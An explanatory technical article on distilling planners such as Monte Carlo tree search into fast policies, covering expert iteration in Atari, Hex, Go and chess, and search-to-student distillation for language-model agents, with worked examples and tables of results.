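# Distilling search into fast policies for language-model agents

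## Planning, reacting and the cost of search

Distilling search is a machine-learning method that trains a policy to reproduce a planner's decisions. A planner is a procedure that explores and evaluates several possible futures before choosing an action. A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps the situation an agent observes to its next action. Developers run the planner during training and use its recorded decisions to train the policy, which then chooses actions without the planner. Researchers developed the method in programs that play board games, where they repeat it in a loop called expert iteration. They now apply it to language-model agents, in which a large language model, a network that produces text piece by piece, operates a web browser, a code repository or other tools.

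Researchers distill search into fast policies to save computation. A planner often makes better decisions than a model that acts immediately, but it can use many times as much computation on each decision.

### The agent loop

An agent reads an observation (a web page, say, or the output of a command), takes an action, receives a new observation and goes round again until the task ends. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, write this loop compactly. Let $u$ be the user's instruction, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation that follows it. Before step $t$ the agent has the context $c_{t-1} = (u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$, and it draws its next action from the policy $\pi$:

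$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_{t-1})$$

The policy gives every possible action a probability, and the agent samples an action from that distribution. It then appends the action and the new observation to the context.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent in much the same way, but adds that only calls to the environment extend the history. Whatever the model does internally between two such calls does not change the history. A planner may therefore consult its model a hundred times and still have taken only one action from the environment's side. A policy can replace a planner because the two have the same inputs and outputs.

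The simplest language-model agent is ReAct, in which the model writes a brief thought and then one action each turn. Suppose a user asks it to cancel a duplicate order. It could open the order history, search the help pages or message the seller. ReAct picks one and continues from the result. A planner examines where each option leads before it commits, which requires a simulator, a copy of the environment that it can reset, or a model's prediction of what would happen. On a live website, the prediction may be all it has, because some actions, such as messaging the seller, can't be undone.

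The benefit of comparing plans by their outcomes varies widely between tasks. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested a simple planner that proposes up to four plans, carries out each one in a freshly reset environment, and has a language-model judge choose among the outcomes. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 44.0% of tasks with ReAct and 91.8% with the planner. Extra attempts explain only part of this gain. Choosing among three ReAct runs gave 52.6% with the same judge and would have given 60.0% with a perfect one, so the planner must have generated better candidates as well as more of them. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software projects, the planner scored 40.0% against 41.0% for repeated ReAct, so a student model would have had hardly anything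 to learn from the planner there.

### Monte Carlo tree search on a small tree

That planner runs a few complete plans side by side. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses computation more efficiently by growing a tree of possible futures and running more trials on the branches that look promising. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks, calls the four phases of each trial selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation.

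This example uses the duplicate order again, with invented numbers. Ten trials have already run, and each ended with a value between 0 (hopeless) and 1 (task done).

| First action | Trials | Sum of values | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open the order history | 5 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| B: search the help pages | 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| C: message the seller | 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

*Selection.* The planner decides which branch deserves the eleventh trial. A common rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds for trees, which *Scaling Monte Carlo Tree Search on Intel Xeon Phi* (2015) gives as

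$$UCT(j) = \overline{X}_j + C_p \sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here $\overline{X}_j$ is the mean value of branch $j$, $n_j$ is the number of trials it has had and $n$ is the number its parent has had. The square root term is a bonus for branches that have been tried less often, and the constant $C_p$ sets its size. With $C_p = 1$ and $n = 10$, A scores 0.60 + 0.68 = 1.28, B scores 0.50 + 0.88 = 1.38 and C scores 0.20 + 1.07 = 1.27. The planner selects B, although A has the higher average so far.

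In the *expansion* step, the planner adds a node below B for opening an article on duplicate orders, a follow-up it has not yet tried.

In the evaluation step, the planner estimates how good the new position is. Older game programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game, while newer ones use a single estimate from a neural network. A language-model agent might use a model to score the situation. Suppose the score is 0.9.

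The planner then backs up that value along the path to the root, updating each node's trial count and mean. The new node now has one trial with a mean of 0.9. B has four trials with a sum of 2.4, so its mean rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The root goes from ten trials to eleven, and its mean rises from 0.49 to 0.53.

The cycle then repeats. If every further trial through B returns 1 and trials through C keep returning 0.2, the first twenty trials split into 5 for A, 12 for B and 3 for C. The planner takes B, the action with the most trials. The search also produces a richer record than this single choice, the visit distribution, which is the share of trials that went to each possible first action. Here it is 0.25 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.15 for C.

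### Why each branch costs money

Go programs usually run 5,000 search trials per move, according to *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* (2026). In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list 20 to 50 trials as typical for language-model agents. These agents run fewer trials because each one takes more computation, since the model has to generate and read text.

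Language models process text in tokens, units that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers charge by the token. A model reads input tokens and writes output tokens. In the small tree above, if every trial takes one call to propose an action and another to score the result, twenty trials cost forty model calls before the agent has done anything. ReAct would have made one. Wei and colleagues approximate the computation for a whole problem as

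$$C_{\text{total}} \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the proposing or the evaluating model, $T$ the number of tokens that model handles, and $C_{\text{verify}}$ the cost of outside checks such as running a test suite. More branches push up both token counts.

Long tasks make things worse because the model rereads the history at every call, so each step's output adds to the input cost of the next (Yang, Li and colleagues, *Toward Efficient Agents*, 2026). On the 307 tasks of *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote about 1,800 tokens per task and read about 911,000. Input tokens are cheaper than output tokens. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) counts one input token of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as 0.17 of an output token, in line with its prices.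 At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's input would still cost more than eighty times as much as its output. A planner that sends the whole history with every branch multiplies this input cost.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues measured the token use and success of several methods on the same 50 planning tasks, which range from stacking blocks to finding beds for hospital patients. Direct answering asks for a complete plan in one call. Chain of thought has the model reason in writing first. Tree of Thoughts is a planner that, at each of six depths, samples three continuations for every partial plan it holds, has the model score them and keeps the best two. These three methods work offline from the task description alone, while ReAct works online, one tool call at a time. Tokens in the table are input plus output, averaged over four models, and success is the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that a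 method solves.

| Method | Tokens per episode | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 1,500 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Chain of thought | 4,300 | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 32,300 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| ReAct (online) | 25,600 | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |

Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as direct answering, even with heavy pruning. Three continuations at each of six depths would give 3⁶ = 729 complete branches, but keeping only two partial plans at a time limits the search to at most 33 continuations. ReAct does no search but uses nearly as many tokens, mostly because it rereads earlier text. Its success rates were low even though its test was no harder than the offline one. One impermissible action meant failure in both, and an online agent could always have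 fetched the task description, made a complete plan and then carried it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect overconfidence, since the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan and rarely checked the state of the environment first.

All four models are old, and none was trained in long reasoning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them because newer models already do internally part of what these methods add from outside. With 40 tasks and one run each, no difference in success was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the token figures are the results to rely on. Still, Tree of Thoughts lowered success for three of the four models. A plausible cause is that each model did its own scoring. According to Wei and colleagues, when an evaluator tracks correctness poorly, search ends up exploiting its errors, and more search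 can then make the answers worse.

Even an effective planner needs a minimum token budget. Nolasque and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,000 financial questions and compared a single answering call with a system that plans, drafts, checks and repairs. With 1,000 price-weighted tokens per question, the single call got 18% right and the planning system 0.1%, because planning used up the budget. At 1,500 tokens, the planning system led by 24% to 20.6%. At 42,000 tokens, 28 times as many, its lead was only slightly larger, at roughly 44% to 40%.

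### What it means to copy a planner

Distillation is training a student model to reproduce the outputs, or the output probabilities, of a teacher. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. The developer collects $N$ pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the teacher took there, then adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

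as small as possible. This is the cross-entropy loss. It is large when the student gives a low probability to what the teacher did. In a language model an action is a string of tokens, so the loss adds up the log-probability of each token in turn, and practitioners call the procedure supervised fine-tuning. Its best-known weakness is compounding errors: the student's own slips take it into situations that the teacher's records never covered.

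A teacher may also supply a whole distribution $p$ over actions. The cross-entropy between it and the student's distribution $q$ is then

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_a p(a) \log q(a)$$

Take the visit distribution from the small tree as $p$, and suppose that the untrained student gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The cross-entropy, in natural logarithms, is 1.195. It cannot reach zero however well the student learns, because the teacher is itself undecided: a perfect copy would still score 0.938, the entropy of $p$. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

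$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} = H(p,q) - H(p)$$

For these numbers, $KL(p \,\|\, q)$ is 0.258. It is the average, over actions drawn from the teacher, of the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. Since the student cannot change $H(p)$, lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The order of the arguments matters because $KL(q \,\|\, p)$ averages over the student's actions instead, which gives 0.277 here.

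### Three meanings of "fast"

A fast policy acts without an external search procedure. This definition doesn't specify how much the policy writes before it acts, and published work uses "fast" to mean quite different things.

Some fast policies still write a long reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its answer or action. It may run to thousands of tokens in which the model weighs options and drops them. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) classes this as internalised search, with a token count that varies with the model's effort. Removing the planner from such a system avoids the external planning machinery and repeated calls, but perhaps does not save many tokens. Other fast policies, such as ReAct, write only a sentence or two of reasoning per action. The policies that use the fewest tokens write no reasoning and output the action directly.

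The length of reasoning affects results even without distillation. Oh and colleagues ran ReAct on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands across simulated phone apps, using the open model Qwen3.5-27B. It completed 58.4% of the harder tasks with its thinking mode on and 48.0% with it off. On the ordinary tasks, the rates were closer, at 72.4% and 70.0%. The runs with thinking off still included short reasoning, because ReAct prompts for a thought before each action. Anyone who compares a student that reasons at length with a base model that does not will therefore credit the planner with gains that came from the longer reasoning.

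### Measuring what the student keeps

The natural way to grade a student is to divide its score by the planner's. That flatters students whose base model, the same model before distillation, was already good. A better measure is the share of gain retained:

$$\text{share of gain retained} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{planner} - \text{base}}$$

Three invented cases show the difference.

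| Case | Base | Planner | Student | Student ÷ planner | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong base | 50% | 60% | 54% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Weak base | 10% | 60% | 54% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Student learned nothing | 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | 0.00 |

The simple ratio is 0.90 for a student that gained less than half of the improvement available from the planner, and 0.83 for one that gained none.

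The share of the planner's gain that a student keeps is unreliable when the planner barely beats the base. On SWE-bench Verified, the planner that Oota and colleagues tested raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 1.6 percentage points, about as much as its scores varied between random seeds. A student one point above the base would appear to have kept more than 60% of the gain, but that figure would be noise. If the planner does worse than the base, a student gets a higher share by copying more of the decline. GPT-4o fell from 57.5% to 42.5% under Tree of Thoughts, and a student that fell just as far would score a perfect 1.

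The share also doesn't account for token use, so reports should give the planner's and student's token counts alongside it. *Prefix Executability* (2026) cautions that such counts are comparable only within one model, since providers split text into tokens and bill for reasoning differently. Running the planner to make training data also uses tokens, so whether distillation saves tokens overall depends on how many tasks the student later handles.

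## Expert iteration in board games

The idea of running search only during training predates language-model agents. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues used a slow planner to train a fast network for seven Atari video games. In most of the games, the planner ran 10,000 trials, each up to 300 steps deep, before every action. This took seconds, too slow for games that run at 60 frames a second. The planner also used the exact game state from the emulator, the program that simulates the console, which human players can't access. The trained network was a small convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. It chose an action in about 0.0001 seconds, using only the last four frames on the screen. Like the board-game networks below, it did this without writing out any reasoning.

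The planner played each game 800 times, which took a few days of computing per game, and the student learned to imitate its choices by behaviour cloning. To limit compounding errors, Guo and colleagues also tried an interleaved version, a form of DAgger (dataset aggregation). The planner played only the first 200 games. The partly trained student then played the next 200 while the planner recorded what it would have done at each step, and the student retrained on everything collected so far. They repeated this until they had 800 games.

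The table gives average scores. Every player made 5% of its moves at random. DQN, the best real-time Atari program at the time, learned by trial and error without a planner.

| Game | DQN | Student, cloned | Student, interleaved | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
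| Q*bert | 1,952 | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

Both students beat DQN in every game except Pong, where all the scores are near the maximum of 21. Interleaving helped in four games and made little difference in the other three. The interleaved student reached from 28% of the planner's score in Space Invaders to 90% in Pong.

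The students also inherited a limitation of the planner. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface. Collecting six takes longer than the 300 steps the planner looked ahead, so neither the planner nor the students tried to save them.

### The loop

Guo and colleagues' planner stayed the same throughout and made no use of the network it had trained. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, fed the network back into the search and called the resulting loop expert iteration. In their terms the planner is the expert and the student is the apprentice. Their test game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells and the first to connect their own two sides wins. One round of the loop has four steps:

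1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. At each position the expert, a tree search guided by the apprentice, looks for a better move than the apprentice would have played alone.
3. The apprentice trains on what the expert found.
4. The improved apprentice takes the old one's place inside the search, which makes the expert stronger, and the next round begins.

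The guidance in step 2 comes from an extra term in the UCT rule that decides which branch gets the next trial:

$$UCT(s,a) + w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Here $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the apprentice assigns to move $a$ in position $s$, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, and $w$ is a weight, which Anthony and colleagues set to 100. A move with probability 0.6 starts with a bonus of 60, and one with probability 0.1 starts with a bonus of 10. After 99 trials each, the bonuses have fallen to 0.6 and 0.1. The apprentice therefore strongly influences which moves the search tries first, and the results of the trials gradually become the main influence.

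Guidance from the apprentice network improved the search much more than extra computation did. The guided search won 97% of its games against the same search without guidance. Running the network made the search about half as fast, but an unguided search with twice as many trials won only 56% of its games against the original unguided search.

Late in training, the apprentices also played better without search than the experts from earlier rounds had played with it. An apprentice that imitates a fixed planner can surpass it only by luck. The final expert, which had learned only from the rules and its own games, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when each side ran 10,000 trials per move.

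### What the apprentice copies

Guo and colleagues' best students learned only the move that the planner chose, $a^*$, so their loss at position $s$ was the behaviour-cloning loss, $-\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$. Anthony and colleagues proposed copying the whole visit distribution instead. With $n(s)$ trials in total, the policy loss becomes the cross-entropy between that distribution and the apprentice's:

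$$L_{\text{visits}} = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

They compared the two losses on the same 100,000 positions. The resulting networks predicted the search's top move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the single-move target and 47.7% for visit counts. But the network trained on visit counts was stronger by 50 Elo points, give or take 13. A 50-point lead on the Elo rating scale means winning about 57% of games, and a 200-point lead about 75%. Training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, which the apprentice reached in its own play and the search then labelled, added another 120 points. The network then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, an unguided search that ran 10,000 trials per move and was much weaker than the later experts.

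A small example shows what the single-move target throws away. Suppose a search runs 50 trials over three moves, and they split 30, 15 and 5. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), turn such counts into probabilities with a temperature $\tau$:

$$p(a) = \frac{n(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b n(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At temperature 1, each move's probability is its share of the trials. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares the counts of 30, 15 and 5 to get 900, 225 and 25, then divides each by their sum, 1,150. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most-tried move approaches 1.

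| Target | Move A (30 trials) | Move B (15 trials) | Move C (5 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Single move | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one student gives the moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and another gives 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, ranking the two weaker moves in the wrong order. The single-move loss is 0.357 for both, but with the temperature-1 target the losses are 0.930 and 1.251. The single-move target omits the ranking of the alternatives and how close the decision was, so splits of 26 to 24 and 50 to 0 would produce the same label.

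When two moves are nearly equal, a target based on visit counts penalises the apprentice less for preferring the wrong one, so training puts more weight on clear-cut decisions. The visit counts also give the apprentice information about moves the current expert rejected, which matters because the next search in expert iteration will use the apprentice's probabilities for every move.

Visit counts discard things too. They omit the value estimate for each move and everything the search found further down the tree. Anthony and colleagues recovered some of this by giving the network a second output, $V(s)$, an estimate of the chance of winning from position $s$. Its loss is

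$$L_{\text{value}} = -z \log V(s) - (1-z)\log(1-V(s))$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in a game that the apprentice played out from that position. The network trains on the sum of the policy and value losses. In the search, the value output supplements random play as a way of judging new positions.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Silver and colleagues, at the company DeepMind, developed the same loop independently for Go. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, uses one network with a policy output $p$ and a value output $v$, and minimises

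$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_a$ is the search's probability for move $a$, and $z$ is +1 or −1 depending on who won. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small, which helps prevent overfitting. The value targets come from games that the search played. These games give more accurate targets than the apprentice's games but take far more computation to generate. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as they did.

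After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. The network alone, always playing its highest-probability move, was rated 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The network alone was still a strong player, rated close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 with search running on 176 graphics processors.

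Chess programs show the same pattern. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero, which is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, AlphaZero's open-source counterpart. The last row of the table is for a program built for modest hardware, described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). Ratings from different sources are on different scales, so only the gains are worth comparing.

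| Program | Policy alone | With search | Search per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 trials | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 trials | 566 |
| Efficient self-play program (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 trials | 1,593 |

The gain depends heavily on how much the program searches, though with diminishing returns. In the last row, going from 10,000 to 100,000 trials added only 137 of the 1,593 points.

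The gap also shrinks during training. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a search of 800 trials added to Hex networks from three stages of one training run. It added 481 points near the start of training, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. Part of the reason may be that a strong player on a 9×9 board has less room left to improve. On a 13×13 board, search still added 269 points to a fully trained AlphaZero-style network, compared with 123 for its 9×9 equivalent.

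### Chess without search

In expert iteration, the network is used to improve the search. Ruoss and colleagues instead wanted to know how well a network could play chess without tree search if it learned from the best available engine. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single machine. The largest network they trained was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters.

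They tested three things the student could learn to predict:

- *Action values*: Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after each legal move. The policy scores every legal move and plays the best.
- *State values*: the chance of winning from a position. The policy looks at the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- *Behaviour cloning*: Stockfish's chosen move.

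Among small models trained on the same million games, the action-value policy was 492 Elo points above behaviour cloning and the state-value policy was 257 above it. However, a million games yield about 30 times as many action values as positions. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three models the same number of training examples, action values led cloning by 252 points and state values led it by 264. The advantage of action values over state values had therefore come from extra data. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that cloning still trailed because it learns only the best move instead of a distribution over all moves, the same loss of information as in the example above. In Atari, by contrast, Guo and colleagues had found that a student that learned the planner's values did worse than the cloned one in four of the seven games. Nobody seems to have established why the two results differ.

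The value-based policies also have the advantage of examining the result of every legal move before choosing one. This is a one-move search without a tree, and the term "searchless" in this literature often covers policies that do it.

The largest action-value model reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, over 174 games against humans. Its rating against bots was 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: humans resign lost positions that bots play on, humans and bots seldom play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and bots may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The program used Stockfish's move when the model rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed. This was meant to stop the model from switching between winning plans until it lost the win, which sometimes happened because its labels gave every forced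 checkmate a value of 100%, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in five.

In the tournament, the student was rated 2,299, which was 412 points below the Stockfish setup that had labelled its data (2,711). At that gap, the student would score about 9% against its teacher. It was much faster, taking 57 milliseconds per move against Stockfish's roughly 1,500. But Leela Chess Zero with 400 search trials took 116 milliseconds and was 559 points stronger than the student, so leaving out search was not the most efficient way to play good chess.

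Later networks have done better with far less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network that treats each square of the board as a token. The training data were visit distributions from Leela's self-play games. Playing the policy's top move takes one pass through the network.

| Searchless player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
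|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, best value after each move | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest model | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

The policy was rated 75 points higher than the older model with less than a fiftieth of the computation, although each rating is uncertain by about 37 points.

It is less clear how strong these players are in human terms. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls the Chessformer policy grandmaster-level and reports a 5–0 score against a player rated above 2,100. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master". They point out that the ratings come from online blitz and matches between engines, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. The ranking of the models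 is also unstable. In *CHSM8* (2026), Ruoss and colleagues' three models, from smallest to largest, have ratings of 2,403, 2,584 and 2,505 against Stockfish, so the middle-sized model ranks highest.

Miłosz and colleagues also argue that imitating a search is a poor way to learn to play without one. A move chosen by search may depend on precise follow-up moves that the network will not find by itself. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a weaker player without search reaches different ones. To address this, they had the Chessformer policy play against itself without search and learn from the results. The best of many configurations gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, and some of that gain is probably luck from picking the best result. The mismatch is real in principle, but correcting it has improved play only slightly so far.

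The same experiments show that puzzles are a poor substitute for games. A copy of the network trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but lost 258 Elo points. Puzzle accuracy also falls as solutions get longer. The original network solved 99.9% of checkmates in one move but 58.0% of those in five.

### Trading training for search

If more training can make up for less search, a developer can choose where to spend. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the exchange rate in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models of different sizes, saved snapshots along the way, and tested snapshots from the 9×9 board with searches of between 1 and 512 nodes per move. For a given playing strength, ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much computation in play. As a formula, with $k$ a constant that depends on the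 strength wanted,

$$\log_{10} C_{\text{play}} \approx k - 1.18 \, \log_{10} C_{\text{train}}$$

By this rule, a model with 100 times as much training needs a search only 1/225 as large to play equally well. The search can't shrink below one node, at which point the network chooses the move without searching.

Jones had expected computation to go much further during play than during training. His explanation for the result is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions at once. Whether extra training reduces total computation depends on how often the model will play. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training uses as much computation as a million searched moves. Ten times as much training adds the equivalent of nine million searched moves, and cuts the search needed for each later move to one fifteenth. The extra training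 then reduces total computation if the model plays more than about 9.6 million moves.

Jones's rule for trading training against search comes from models that searched 64 nodes for every move of their training games, so much of the extra training computation was itself search, done in advance. It also comes from Hex on a 9×9 board, a small game in which Jones's best models matched perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar returns to training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but the exchange rate between training and search is Jones's result for Hex.

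His finding is compatible with the large gaps in strength between AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero and the same systems' networks without search. With more training, a network without search can match an older network that uses it. Adding search to the new network makes it stronger again, until search can no longer find better moves.

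## Training on the result of a search

A developer can train a student on a few results of a finished search and discard the search tree. The board-game students learned from chosen moves, visit distributions and values. A language model can also learn from written results, such as a planned sequence of steps or an explanation of the choice.

In the duplicate-order example, the planner chose to search the help pages after running twenty trials. The table lists what a developer could take from those trials. The last two rows are invented, and the other values follow from the trials as described earlier.

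| Result | In the example | What it tells the student |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | Search the help pages | What to do in this situation |
| Ranking | Help pages, order history, seller | Which alternative is next best |
| Values | 0.87, 0.60, 0.20 | How much another choice would cost |
| Best line | Search the help pages, open the article on duplicate orders, follow its cancellation link | Which later steps make the first one good |
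| Explanation | The article links to a cancellation form, so the seller need not be involved | A reason that may apply to other orders |

The chosen action is the easiest result to store and imitate, but the student must infer which features of the situation led the search to choose it. A ranking also orders the rejected actions, without showing whether the top two actions were nearly tied. Values show this, but scoring every available action, as the value-based chess policies do, is impractical for an agent that can type any command.

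The best line, which chess programmers call the principal variation, is the sequence of moves that the planner predicts if both sides play well. In a task without an opponent, it is the best plan found. After the search, a person or, more often, a language model writes the explanation from the other results, so the explanation can be wrong even when the search was right.

### Copying answers and actions

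Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested how much a language model can learn from final answers alone. The title borrows a distinction from psychology between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In their usage, a System 1 model answers directly, while a System 2 method has the model generate intermediate text first, with or without search. The same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, was both teacher and student. For questions with short answers, the procedure was:

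1. Run the System 2 method several times on a question whose correct answer is unknown.
2. Keep the majority answer, or drop the question if there is no majority.
3. Delete the intermediate text.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the kept answer directly.

The System 2 method takes a question $x$ and produces intermediate text $z$ and an answer $y$, but the student's loss is only $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$.

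The methods in the table below are much simpler than tree search. In Rephrase and Respond, the model restates the question in more detail and then answers it. Yu and colleagues used this for two puzzles: joining the last letters of given words, and tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. In System 2 Attention, which Yu and colleagues used for trivia questions with a biased prompt, the model first rewrites the prompt to remove irrelevant or slanted material. Sampling repeatedly and voting on the answers adds a small search. The figures in brackets are the average numbers of tokens generated.

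| Task | Direct answer | System 2 method | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 30.0% (27) | 44.5% (42) | 98.0% (26) |
| Coin flips | 56.1% (62) | 77.2% (112) | 75.7% (50) |
| Trivia, biased prompt | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |

On coin flips, the student kept 93% of the gain and used less than half as many tokens as its teacher. But much of the difficulty came from the wording. Telling the original model that "flip means reverse" raised its accuracy to 66.8%, about half of the improvement from rephrasing, so the student may have learned mainly how to interpret the question.

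The last-letter student did far better than its teacher, probably in part because of the vote. All right answers to this puzzle are identical but wrong ones can vary, so the majority answer can be right much more often than a single attempt. Without the filter, the student scored 87.5%. Practice on the task also explains a good part of the gain. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, it reached 69.5% without any rephrasing. The same control on coin flips gave 54.5%, slightly below the original model, so the student needed the System 2 method there.

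The approach failed on complex mathematics problems that require chain of thought. Yu and colleagues compare this to people, who also cannot do some tasks without deliberate reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the deleted intermediate results differ for each mathematics problem, so a student that answers directly has to compute them all internally. Rephrasing a coin question, by contrast, supplies the same clarification every time, and training can build that into the model.

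A student can also learn to produce the useful intermediate steps without searching for them. *Zero-Shot Multi-Hop Question Answering via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) does this for questions that need several facts, such as which of two films has the older director. Each action is a sub-question ("Who directed this film?"). A retrieval program finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and GPT-3.5 answers the sub-question from them. MCTS explores different sequences of up to four sub-questions over 20 iterations, and GPT-3.5 scores how useful each sequence was. Lee and colleagues took the sequence with the highest total value and fine-tuned the model to ask each of its sub-questions in turn. They used only 100 training questions for each benchmark.

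The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. The one-step baseline retrieves passages once, then answers. The step-by-step baseline retrieves new passages at each step of a chain of thought and has 15 worked examples in its prompt.

| Benchmark | One step | Step by step | Search | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.6 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 59.6 |
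| 2WikiMultihopQA | 46.5 | 59.2 | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| MuSiQue | 22.8 | 29.4 | 32.8 | 30.9 |

The student was more than ten times as fast as the search. It kept 77%, 104% and 81% of the search's gain over the one-step baseline, and 67%, 110% and 44% of the gain over the step-by-step baseline. The second set is more informative because breaking a question into steps helps even without search. Neither baseline is ideal; a better one would be the untrained model asking sub-questions in the same format.

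On MuSiQue, the student matched the search on questions that need two facts but scored lower than the search on those that need three or four. This pattern did not hold on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the student beat the search on four-fact questions, 75.1 to 71.4.

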